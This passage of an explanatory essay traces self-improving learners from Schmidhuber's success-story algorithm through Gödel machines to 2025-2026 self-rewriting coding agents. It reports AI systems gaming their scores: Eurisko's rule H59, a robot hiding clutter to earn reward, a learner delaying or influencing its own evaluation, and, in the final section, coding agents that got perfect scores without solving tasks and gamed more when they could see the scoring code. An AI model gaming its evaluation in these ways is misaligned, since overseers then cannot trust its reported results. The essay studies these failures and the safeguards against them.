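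The numbers are small. EndSelfMod was one of 19 instructions, so about 9 of the 167 changes would have involved it if they had targeted instructions at random. The five changes to IncP in a single cell are harder to explain by chance, but many of the surviving changes were concentrated on a few cells anyway.

The share of the learner's changes that survived seems to have fallen over time. After two million steps, about 1 in 930 of its changes was still on the stack. Schmidhuber later counted between 4,000 and 6,600 changes per million steps, which suggests a total of at least 4 million over the learner's life. Only 185 survived to the end, fewer than 1 in 20,000. One might expect the share to grow if the learner were getting better at modifying itself. But the fall doesn't rule out learning to learn, because improvements become harder to find as performance rises and the early surviving changes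 had not yet been tested many times.

Neither the 1994 report nor the 1997 paper reports a direct test of how much a learner gains from learning how to modify itself. Such a test would compare how fast two self-modifying learners improve on the same tasks. Both could change the probabilities of ordinary instructions, but only one could change how it selected IncProb and its arguments.

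## What the reward test could not guarantee

The success-story algorithm (SSA) keeps a change to the policy as long as the learner has earned reward faster since the change than before it. Faster reward after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it. Schmidhuber and his co-authors knew this, listed several limits of the method, and replied to most of them.

### When the environment changes at the same time

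A hypothetical learner earns a reward of 0.1 per step for its first 100 steps. SSA makes its first check at time 100. The environment then changes so that the same behaviour earns twice the reward, and at the same time the learner makes a harmful change to its policy that cuts its reward by a fifth. It now earns 0.16 per step, but its old policy would have earned 0.2.

The program calls SSA again at time 200:

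| Period | Reward | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the harmful change | 16 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Since the start of life | 26 | 200 | 0.13 |

The change passes the test. Under these conditions, SSA would keep any change that cut the learner's reward by less than half. It could just as easily undo a good change: if the environment had halved the reward while the change raised it by a fifth, the averages would be 0.06 and 0.08, and the change would fail.

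In his 1994 report, Schmidhuber accepted that a learner cannot determine whether outside events or its own earlier actions changed its reward. He argued that without further knowledge it can only keep the strategy with the best results so far. Schmidhuber and colleagues added in 1997 that "no bias shift is safe forever", meaning that later evidence can still count against any change to the policy.

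Whether it does depends on how long the environment stays generous. If the environment returns to normal at time 200, the learner earns only 0.08 per step from then on. By time 500 its average since the harmful change is 40/400 = 0.1, the same as its average since birth, 50/500. SSA treats a tie as a failure, so it undoes the change at the next check. But if the environment stays generous, the average since the change remains 0.16, and the average since birth approaches that figure but never reaches it. The harmful change then passes every later check, and the learner loses a fifth of its possible reward for the rest of its life. The reply therefore works only if reward later falls, because SSA cannot measure what the old policy would have earned.

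The learner can also repair the damage. If a new change at time 200 brings the reward back up to 0.2 per step, the averages at time 300 are 0.2 since the repair, 0.18 since the harmful change and 0.153 since birth. SSA keeps both changes, and the harmful one now looks better than before because its average includes the reward earned after the repair. Schmidhuber expected most harmful changes that survived to do so because later useful changes more than made up for them. He did not think this was a disaster, since the learner could always reverse an old change by making new ones.

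The older a change was, the less likely the program was to undo it. In one of the 1994 experiments, once the stack held 120 changes, the 100 oldest seemed extremely safe, and the program rarely undid any but the ten most recent. For an old change to survive, the reward rate since that change has to beat only the slow rate from early in the learner's life. This protects useful early changes, but it would protect a harmful one equally well.

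### Why the learner may delay its own evaluation

The instruction EndSelfMod lets the learner influence when the success-story algorithm checks the learner's changes. Schmidhuber allowed this, even though it seems to weaken the check, because reward may arrive late and some changes help only in combination.

For example, suppose a learner has been earning an average reward of 0.2 per step. One change lowers this to 0.1, and a second, 50 steps later, raises it to 0.4. A check between the two would undo the first change. If SSA first checks more than 25 steps after the second change, the average reward since the first change is above 0.2, so SSA keeps both.

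Two things limit the delay. SSA counts the time spent waiting, and each instruction has a minimum probability, which keeps the expected delay finite. In the 1994 experiments, the chance of going 5,000 instructions without EndSelfMod was below 1%, while the learner ran for a billion time steps.

The 1997 version has weaker safeguards. After EndSelfMod, the program waits for a set number of non-zero rewards before it calls SSA, and the learner cannot change its policy in the meantime. If the number is five, as in the arithmetic experiment, a robot that reaches its goal every 100 steps completes the wait in 500 steps. If a bad change makes it reach the goal only every 10,000 steps, the wait lasts 50,000 steps. The changes that make rewards rarest therefore stay in force longest. Punishments count as non-zero rewards, so SSA would soon check a change that led to frequent punishment.

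The minimum probability still helps here, because it keeps every instruction possible, so the learner may eventually find some reward by chance. But that could take very long in a hard task. A limit on the number of steps, after which the program must call SSA, would solve this problem.

### Damage that remains after SSA undoes a change

SSA restores the policy's old probabilities but not the world in which the learner acts. Schmidhuber's learners still improved when the changes left behind were minor. In the 1994 task with 30 variables, the program never cleared the learner's work cells. After ten million steps, almost all the cells held numbers quite different from their starting values, and some of these numbers were large, yet average reward had risen more than sevenfold.

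Lasting damage can do more harm, because SSA may respond by undoing a good change. In another invented example, a robot earns 0.1 per step until time 100, when a good change doubles its reward to 0.2. At time 200, a bad change leads it to push a crate into a doorway, where the crate sticks. SSA soon undoes the bad change, but the doorway stays blocked, which cuts the robot's reward by 60%. The robot now earns 0.08 per step with the good change and would earn 0.04 without it.

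After the doorway is blocked, the average reward since the good change falls steadily. At time 700 it is 60/600 = 0.1, the same as the average since birth, 70/700. At the next check, SSA undoes the good change, which was the best thing the robot had learned, and the robot's reward drops to 0.04.

Schmidhuber hoped that learners would find ways to repair such damage. He also made it a condition of using the method that the learner's experiments should not change the environment so much that earlier knowledge becomes useless. He wrote that the fixed procedure, which monitors only the probabilities, is an attempt to control a complex world by controlling a small part of it.

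One of the examples in *Gödel Machines* is a robot that dies if its tank runs empty or it falls off a cliff. SSA can judge a change only after the learner has used it for a while, so it would never get to check a change that sent this robot over the cliff. The experiments with SSA had no such dangers. In the mazes with Levin search, hitting a wall ended the running program, and the robot went back to the start before the next one.

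### Reward and what the designer wanted

Learners under SSA could not write to their own score, unlike Eurisko's rule H59, which had in effect done so. But they could still earn reward in ways the designer had not intended. Schmidhuber wrote in 1994 that a user may have many tasks in mind, but the learner's only task is to collect as much reward as possible.

The arithmetic experiment contained a small gap of this kind. The test accepted any answer within 0.0001 of the correct value. The last function was the eighth power of x + y − z, which is so small for small values of x + y − z that zero counted as correct whenever x + y − z lay between about −0.316 and 0.316. If the environment had drawn all three numbers evenly from 0 to 1, zero would have been accepted in about 31% of trials. The gap did no visible harm, since the learner's final program actually computed the function. A trial ended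 only with an accepted answer, so a program that always answered zero would have got stuck at the first trial where x + y − z fell outside that range.

Without such a safeguard, SSA would favour the shortcut. If a teacher rewards a robot whenever the floor looks clear, the robot may earn reward sooner by pushing things under the bed than by putting them away. A change that makes the robot do this passes the test, even though every average that SSA calculates is accurate.

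Schmidhuber left this problem to people. He considered the choice of reward one way a programmer gives the learner prior knowledge, and suggested that a teacher could steer the learner by changing how the environment generates reward. But he regarded the teacher as part of the environment, which the learner can influence. The learner might therefore find ways to influence the teacher, and SSA would keep those that brought reward faster.

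The reward may even favour a learner that stops learning. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes environments in which a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb", because it only has to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its own software. A learner under SSA couldn't do that, but it could lower the probability of every other instruction to the allowed minimum.

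### No promise of speed or of the best policy

Schmidhuber and colleagues stated that SSA does not guarantee a steady rise in reward or the policy with the highest total reward. They could not say in general how fast a learner would improve, since this depends on the environment and on the instructions the designer provides. They argued that other methods, including Q-learning, could not guarantee finding the best policy within a given time either.

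An example from *The New AI* shows how a record of rising reward can mislead. Schmidhuber imagined a learner that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n.

| Trial | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 900 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 |

For the first nine trials, a policy of always opening the left box brings the highest total. A good learner should work out the pattern and switch in trial 10. Schmidhuber did not apply this example to SSA, but SSA would give the learner no reason to switch. The left box contains more each time, so the rate of reward keeps rising and a change that favours this box passes every check. To switch, the learner would have to open the right box by chance and then make that choice more likely.

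SSA is also useless where reward falls whatever the learner does, because it then undoes every change it tests. In a purely random environment, no change is worth keeping. Like every other way of learning, SSA needs regularities that connect past and future.

### Why the method stayed small

In the published experiments, no learner bypassed the fixed procedure. This is only modest evidence that the procedure is secure, because the learners had no instruction that could reach it. The experiments don't show whether it would stop a learner with access to the rest of the computer. But when researchers explain why the method did not spread, they cite its speed and efficiency, not a failure of the procedure.

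The 1994 learner took about half a day on a workstation to run for a billion steps, and it still had not fully mastered the task with 30 variables. Schmidhuber wrote that he was not trying to persuade anyone to use his low-level programming language on real problems. For large tasks, he recommended more powerful instructions, each of which might be a complete learning method for a neural network.

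Low-level instructions are a problem because so few combinations are useful. With the 19 instructions used in 1994, an instruction and its three arguments can take 19^4 = 130,321 forms. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes this as the historical obstacle to scaling up self-improving programs, which had to search through vast numbers of possible changes to assembly-like code or network weights. According to the survey, language models have eased the problem by greatly reducing the number of changes worth trying.

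SSA also gets little information from each test. It compares two averages, then keeps or undoes everything the learner changed during the period being tested. Gradient descent instead adjusts each of a network's weights separately, even if there are millions, and much of the later research on learning to learn used it. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), which trained one network to adjust the weights of another, contrasted SSA with Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks of 1992 and 1993. It called those networks perhaps the most general approach and noted that gradient descent can train the network and its learning algorithm together. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described SSA as an early promising example, but said that self-modifying policies had "not yet been scaled" to modern neural networks that learn from reward.

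Schmidhuber had his own reasons for moving on from SSA. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002), he wanted to give each candidate program time in proportion to its probability, as Levin search does. He wrote that his earlier self-improving systems, including those with SSA, generally did not come close to this standard. SSA sets no such limit, so a poor change can take a lot of time before a check removes it. A year later he criticised SSA for relying on measured reward, where his Gödel machine would require a proof. Yet in 2011 he still thought the method worth reviving, describing it as "waiting to be re-discovered".

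Kirsch and Schmidhuber pointed out in 2022 that SSA explores slowly because it follows a single history, one change after another. It may also make poor use of modern hardware, which can run many copies of a program at once. Their alternative, fitness monotonic execution, keeps a collection of self-modifying networks and runs the more successful ones more often. They compared it with hill climbing, which makes random changes by a fixed rule and keeps the best result, in two tests they called minimalistic. The two methods did equally well at choosing between two slot machines, one of which always paid out. The self-modifying networks improved faster at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

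The idea of speeding up reward has outlasted the procedure. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, cites the 1997 paper in describing learning as a rise in expected reward over time and learning to learn as an acceleration of that rise. But Kirsch pursues this aim mainly with neural networks, and later with language models that carry out research.

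Running several versions side by side could also help with the problem of luck. In the example of the generous environment, one copy of the learner could keep the old policy while another tried the harmful change. After 100 steps the first would have earned 20 and the second 16, and the mistake would be obvious. This is easy in a simulation, where the copies can run in identical worlds. A single robot in a real building has only one history, and SSA was meant for that situation.

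## From stored solutions to proofs and tests, 2002 to 2026

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) of 2002 learns by storing whole programs that work, whereas his earlier learners adjusted probabilities. A year later he proposed the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Several self-rewriting programs of 2025 and 2026 are named after the Gödel machine. But like the success-story algorithm (SSA), they evaluate changes by testing them, so some of the old problems with credit and scores have returned.

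### Storing programs that work

In his 2002 report, Schmidhuber objected that adaptive Levin search raised the probabilities of successful instructions in a rather arbitrary way. Every increase makes other instructions less likely, which can quickly distort the designer's initial probabilities. With γ = 0.2, the plain learner's formula lowers the probability of every competing instruction by a fifth after each success. After one success, a program made of five competing instructions is only 0.8^5 = 0.33 times as likely as before, so the search takes about three times as long to reach it. After ten successes, with no lower limit on the probabilities, it takes about 70,000 times as long.

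OOPS works through a sequence of tasks. For each new task, it searches for a program that solves that task and all the earlier ones, then stores the program in memory that no later program can change. A later program can run a stored program as a subroutine, or copy it into temporary memory, edit the copy and run that.

Freezing a program doesn't make any other working program less likely. Storing routes as programs would therefore have avoided the trouble in the 1997 maze, where learning to reach the fifth goal made the sixth harder to find. But in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, a shorter paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber expected useful code to become harder to find as the store grew, so that much of what later programs learned would be how to find and edit earlier ones.

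OOPS also limits the time it spends on each candidate. If P(p) is the probability of a program p and T is the total search time so far, then the time t(p) spent on creating and testing p must satisfy

t(p) ≤ P(p) · T.

For example, suppose a program with a probability of 1 in 1,000 solves the task in 50 steps. An ideal searcher that followed this rule would find a solution within 50,000 steps. OOPS may need eight times as long, or 400,000 steps, because three things can each double the time it needs. It divides its time between two searches, it repeatedly doubles its time limit because no one knows the right limit in advance, and it must reset the tasks after failed tests.

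One of the two searches tests all possible programs on all the tasks so far. The other tests only extensions of the latest successful program, and only on the new task. It can skip the old tasks because a program gets further instructions only when it runs past its current end. The latest successful program finishes the old tasks before that point, so extending it cannot change what it does on them.

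In OOPS, a program under test can temporarily change the probabilities of its own next instructions. One instruction, for example, raises the probability of every instruction in a chosen stored program. OOPS can therefore learn better ways to search. After a failed test, it restores the old probabilities and the rest of the task's state, which is possible because its tasks exist only inside the computer. SSA could restore only the policy, so a crate stuck in a doorway stayed there.

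### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

The system first learned to write n ones followed by n twos, for n up to 30, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, and it solved every case up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has 1,073,741,823 moves. An earlier learning program by Langley had managed five disks, or 31 moves.

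OOPS could do this because it searched for programs rather than sequences of moves. A short recursive program can solve the puzzle by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, then moving the others on top of it. The easier task helped because its solution is also recursive. When Schmidhuber started the system directly on the puzzle, it got no further than three disks in a week.

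This is good evidence that stored solutions can speed up later learning, although Schmidhuber chose a very suitable first task. He also gave the system instructions for moving a disk and for exchanging the roles of two pegs, and made some useful instructions more likely from the start. He acknowledged that the way he presented the puzzle contained "substantial, nontrivial prior knowledge".

OOPS avoids the problem of credit assignment more than it solves it. The puzzle is finished when the first two pegs are empty, which a program can check immediately, and each test starts from the same position. No such check existed for whether a concept in Eurisko was interesting, or whether a change to a learning procedure would help over a lifetime. Lenat provided some of the missing judgement himself, and Schmidhuber described Eurisko in the same report as a "human-assisted self-improver".

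### Rewriting only after a proof

People still had to write OOPS's search procedure. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that can change even this part. The machine starts with a program for earning reward and a procedure that searches for proofs. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would raise its expected utility, it makes the rewrite. Utility is a number that expresses what the designer wants, such as the total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

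The proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than leaving the machine as it is to keep searching for other rewrites. A small improvement that would prevent a much larger one therefore fails this test. This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, within the limits of what it can prove.

In principle, requiring a proof avoids several problems of the earlier systems. SSA could keep a harmful change because the environment happened to start giving more reward at the same time. A proof of a change's value doesn't rely on such a coincidence. A robot with information about cliffs could also reject a fatal change without trying it. The machine doesn't need protected code like Eurisko's, because it can change its evaluator only if the change is useful by the current standard.

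But a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from the axioms, the statements that the machine takes for granted. These have to describe its hardware, its environment and its utility function. Suppose a robot has a false axiom that pushing a crate through a doorway never blocks the doorway. The robot might prove that a policy of pushing crates through doorways will save time, then rewrite itself to follow that policy and block its own route, even though every step of the proof was correct. If the axioms didn't cover crates and doorways, the robot might find no proof either way and miss a useful change.

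The utility function causes a similar problem, because every proof of improvement relies on the initial utility function, including any mistakes in it. If a robot's utility counts how often the floor looks clear, the robot may be able to prove that it should push things under the bed. Under SSA, it would have had to find this trick by chance. Likewise, if Lenat had defined utility as the total Worth of Eurisko's rules, adding a parasitic rule like H59 could have been a provable improvement.

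Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof in the machine's formal system, so the machine may have to pass over some useful rewrites. In practice, finding suitable axioms is the greater difficulty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial without restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a new testing tool that seems certain to help a program that writes code with a language model may still confuse the model in some settings. No one has a set of axioms from which to derive how the model will respond.

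### Agents that rewrite and test themselves

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), works with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants.

In each round, DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reviews its own test results, proposes one improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. DGM then tests the new agent on programming tasks. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

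A DGM agent can edit its own Python code, which includes its tools, its instructions to the language model and the order of its steps. It can't change the language model, the tests, the archive or the procedure that picks parents. In this respect DGM resembles incremental self-improvement, in which a fixed procedure evaluated the learner's changes to a table of probabilities. But DGM agents can change much more of themselves.

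DGM produced 80 new agents in each of its main runs. On a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems reported in Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned, for instance, to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The agents also seem to have become better at improving their successors, because progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes.

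The archive also limits the damage from bad edits. Eurisko had only one working copy, so the program stopped when it overwrote part of Lisp. If a DGM agent loses the ability to edit code, it is discarded and its parent remains available. All agents also run in isolated environments.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, much as every instruction in Schmidhuber's learners kept a minimum probability. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

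Ren and colleagues group DGM with other systems inspired by the Gödel machine, including Gödel Agent (2025), which replaces parts of its own code as it runs. They all depend on some measure of success. DGM's measure has an obvious gap, because an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its own score and the number of its children, but not on how well its descendants do. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that was better at programming would also be better at rewriting itself.

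### Credit for descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to its descendants' success. Their system, HGM, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, starts from the same agent as DGM. Again the agents edit their own code, while the language models, the tests and the rules for choosing agents stay fixed. But HGM rates an agent as a parent by the results of its clade, the agent together with all its descendants:

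clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

Suppose every agent takes ten tests. Agent A passes 6, and its two children pass 3 each. Agent B passes 4, and its two children pass 6 and 8. DGM would favour A as a parent because A passed more tests than B and both have the same number of children. HGM would favour B because its clade score is 18/30 = 0.6, compared with 12/30 = 0.4 for A. HGM chooses partly at random, so an agent with few results still has a chance of being picked.

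SSA had similarly credited a change with all later reward, but that reward could rise because the world had changed. HGM resets the test environment each time, so an agent's score doesn't depend on when it is tested. HGM also compares several lines of descent, while SSA followed a single history.

The clade score still doesn't show which change caused an improvement. If an agent makes a harmful edit and its child reverses it, the child's success counts toward the agent's score. Under SSA, a later repair could improve the record of a harmful change in the same way. Even an agent whose edit did nothing gets credit if its descendants do well. H59 gained from the work of other rules in a somewhat similar way, but HGM's records are accurate.

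Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could act as a Gödel machine would, but only under assumptions that make the original problem much easier. The original machine has one life, in which searching for proofs takes time away from earning reward. In the simplified setting, only the final agent's score counts, tests can be repeated, proofs use no resources and every rewrite uses the same amount. HGM also has to estimate each clade's potential from a limited number of tests.

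The table compares the two systems after 800 test runs each. The first two rows show the correlation between each system's rating of an agent and the best result among that agent's descendants, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with descendants' best result, SWE-bench | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with descendants' best result, Polyglot | 0.38 | 0.63 |
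| Final score on 60 SWE-bench tasks, starting from 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score on Polyglot, starting from 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | 2,385 | 347 |

The correlations support the use of clades, though the size of the advantage depends on how the ratings are weighted. The figures in the table give more weight to ratings based on more tests. Without this weighting, the correlations on SWE-bench are 0.41 for DGM and 0.51 for HGM. The final scores on SWE-bench differ by only two tasks out of 60. HGM's saving in processor time is much clearer, but it comes partly from running rewrites and tests in parallel.

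In a longer run on all 500 tasks of the same benchmark, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues warned that agents can fit a benchmark too closely, so they also tested the best agent on unseen tasks from a related collection. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the original agent, so at least part of the improvement carried over.

A successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the clade score but gives the agents better evidence about what to change. In DGM and HGM, an agent usually bases a change on one failed task. In the new system, an agent can also compare its work on two tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. The agents still edit their own code and cannot change the language model, the tests or the selection rules.

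A simplified version of Liu and colleagues' model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a task depends on four features of an agent, one of which is faulty. An agent that sees one failure and picks a feature to repair at random has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the faulty one. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two features with the first, the chance rises to 1 in 2. But if the tasks failed for different reasons, the features they share may all work, and the comparison would mislead the agent. Their proof that comparisons help assumes that the evidence is sound.

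On Polyglot, their system raised the score of agents using a fairly small language model from 50.8% to 93.3%. The improved agent scored 96.9% when given a different model. These scores are far higher than those of DGM and HGM, but the language models were also newer, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the method of self-improvement.

### When the improver can also change

In DGM, a step written by people turns an agent's test results into an instruction for the next improvement. The agents can't edit this step, and its wording suits only programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction. Each of their agents combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

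The researchers kept the evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of rounds fixed, partly to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation. In the main experiments, they also fixed the procedure for choosing parents. They noted that every real system has some fixed boundary, much as Schmidhuber had concluded in 1993 that not everything in a learner can be adaptive.

The new system did about as well as DGM at programming, and its Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, but the starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. On a task of designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while a version with a frozen meta agent reached 0.213.

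The researchers also tested directly whether the system had learned to learn, which the papers on incremental self-improvement had not done. They moved agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts at improving a task agent but could no longer change itself. The table gives the median gain, over five runs, in the share of correct grades.

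| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the system had learned something about making improvements that was useful in another subject. For example, the meta agents had started to record which earlier changes had worked. The original task agent again failed to use the required format, so part of the gain was probably easy to achieve. The earlier experience also mainly provided a head start, since after 200 attempts with an editable meta agent, the system reached 0.64 with it and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant.

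Like DGM, this system chooses parents by their own scores and their number of children. For the transfer test, however, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose agents by the improvement among their descendants, giving less credit for gains in more distant ones. They reasoned that an improvement many rewrites later has less to do with the original agent. SSA, by contrast, counted reward equally however long after a change it arrived.

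In a further experiment, the agents could rewrite the procedure for choosing parents. Lenat had tried something similar with Eurisko's control loop, but this always produced bugs. The new agents wrote working procedures, including versions of a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. With these procedures, the average score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written procedure. None of these differences was statistically significant. The language model had evidently supplied much of the programming knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko lacked, but letting the agents edit this procedure brought no clear gain.

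### How far the agents resemble H59

In a separate experiment with DGM, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that one agent got a perfect score without solving the intended problem, and that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring functions.

As with H59, the score rose without the achievement it was supposed to measure. In both systems, a high score also made the program more likely to reuse the code that had produced it. People had to examine what the program had done to find the fault, because the score did not show it.

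The two cases differ in how the tricks arose. H59 had no representation of the scoring, so access to the scoring code would have made no difference. The agents' edits come from a language model, which can read a description of a test and work out what would satisfy it. This would explain why gaming was more common when the scoring functions were visible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

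The agent's instructions also ruled out the change it made, whereas nothing in Eurisko forbade what H59 did. A language model may overlook or misread an instruction, so breaking one doesn't prove that it intended to cheat. But an agent that can represent its test may find tricks that random editing would almost never produce, and may find them much sooner.

This difference affects which safeguards are useful. Hiding the evaluator from H59 would have been pointless, so Lenat put some code out of the rules' reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring a similar unmodifiable part that could evaluate and stop the rest of the system. Hiding a test is also worthwhile when agents can represent it, though they may still infer what it rewards from their past results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept their final test tasks from the agents but acknowledged that the agents could still game the training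 scores.

Tests on unfamiliar tasks can at least show whether an improvement is real. The best DGM agent from the SWE-bench run had never worked on Polyglot, but it scored 28.9% there, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench's scoring could not have produced this gain, just as H59's Worth of 999 would not have helped anyone make a discovery outside Eurisko.
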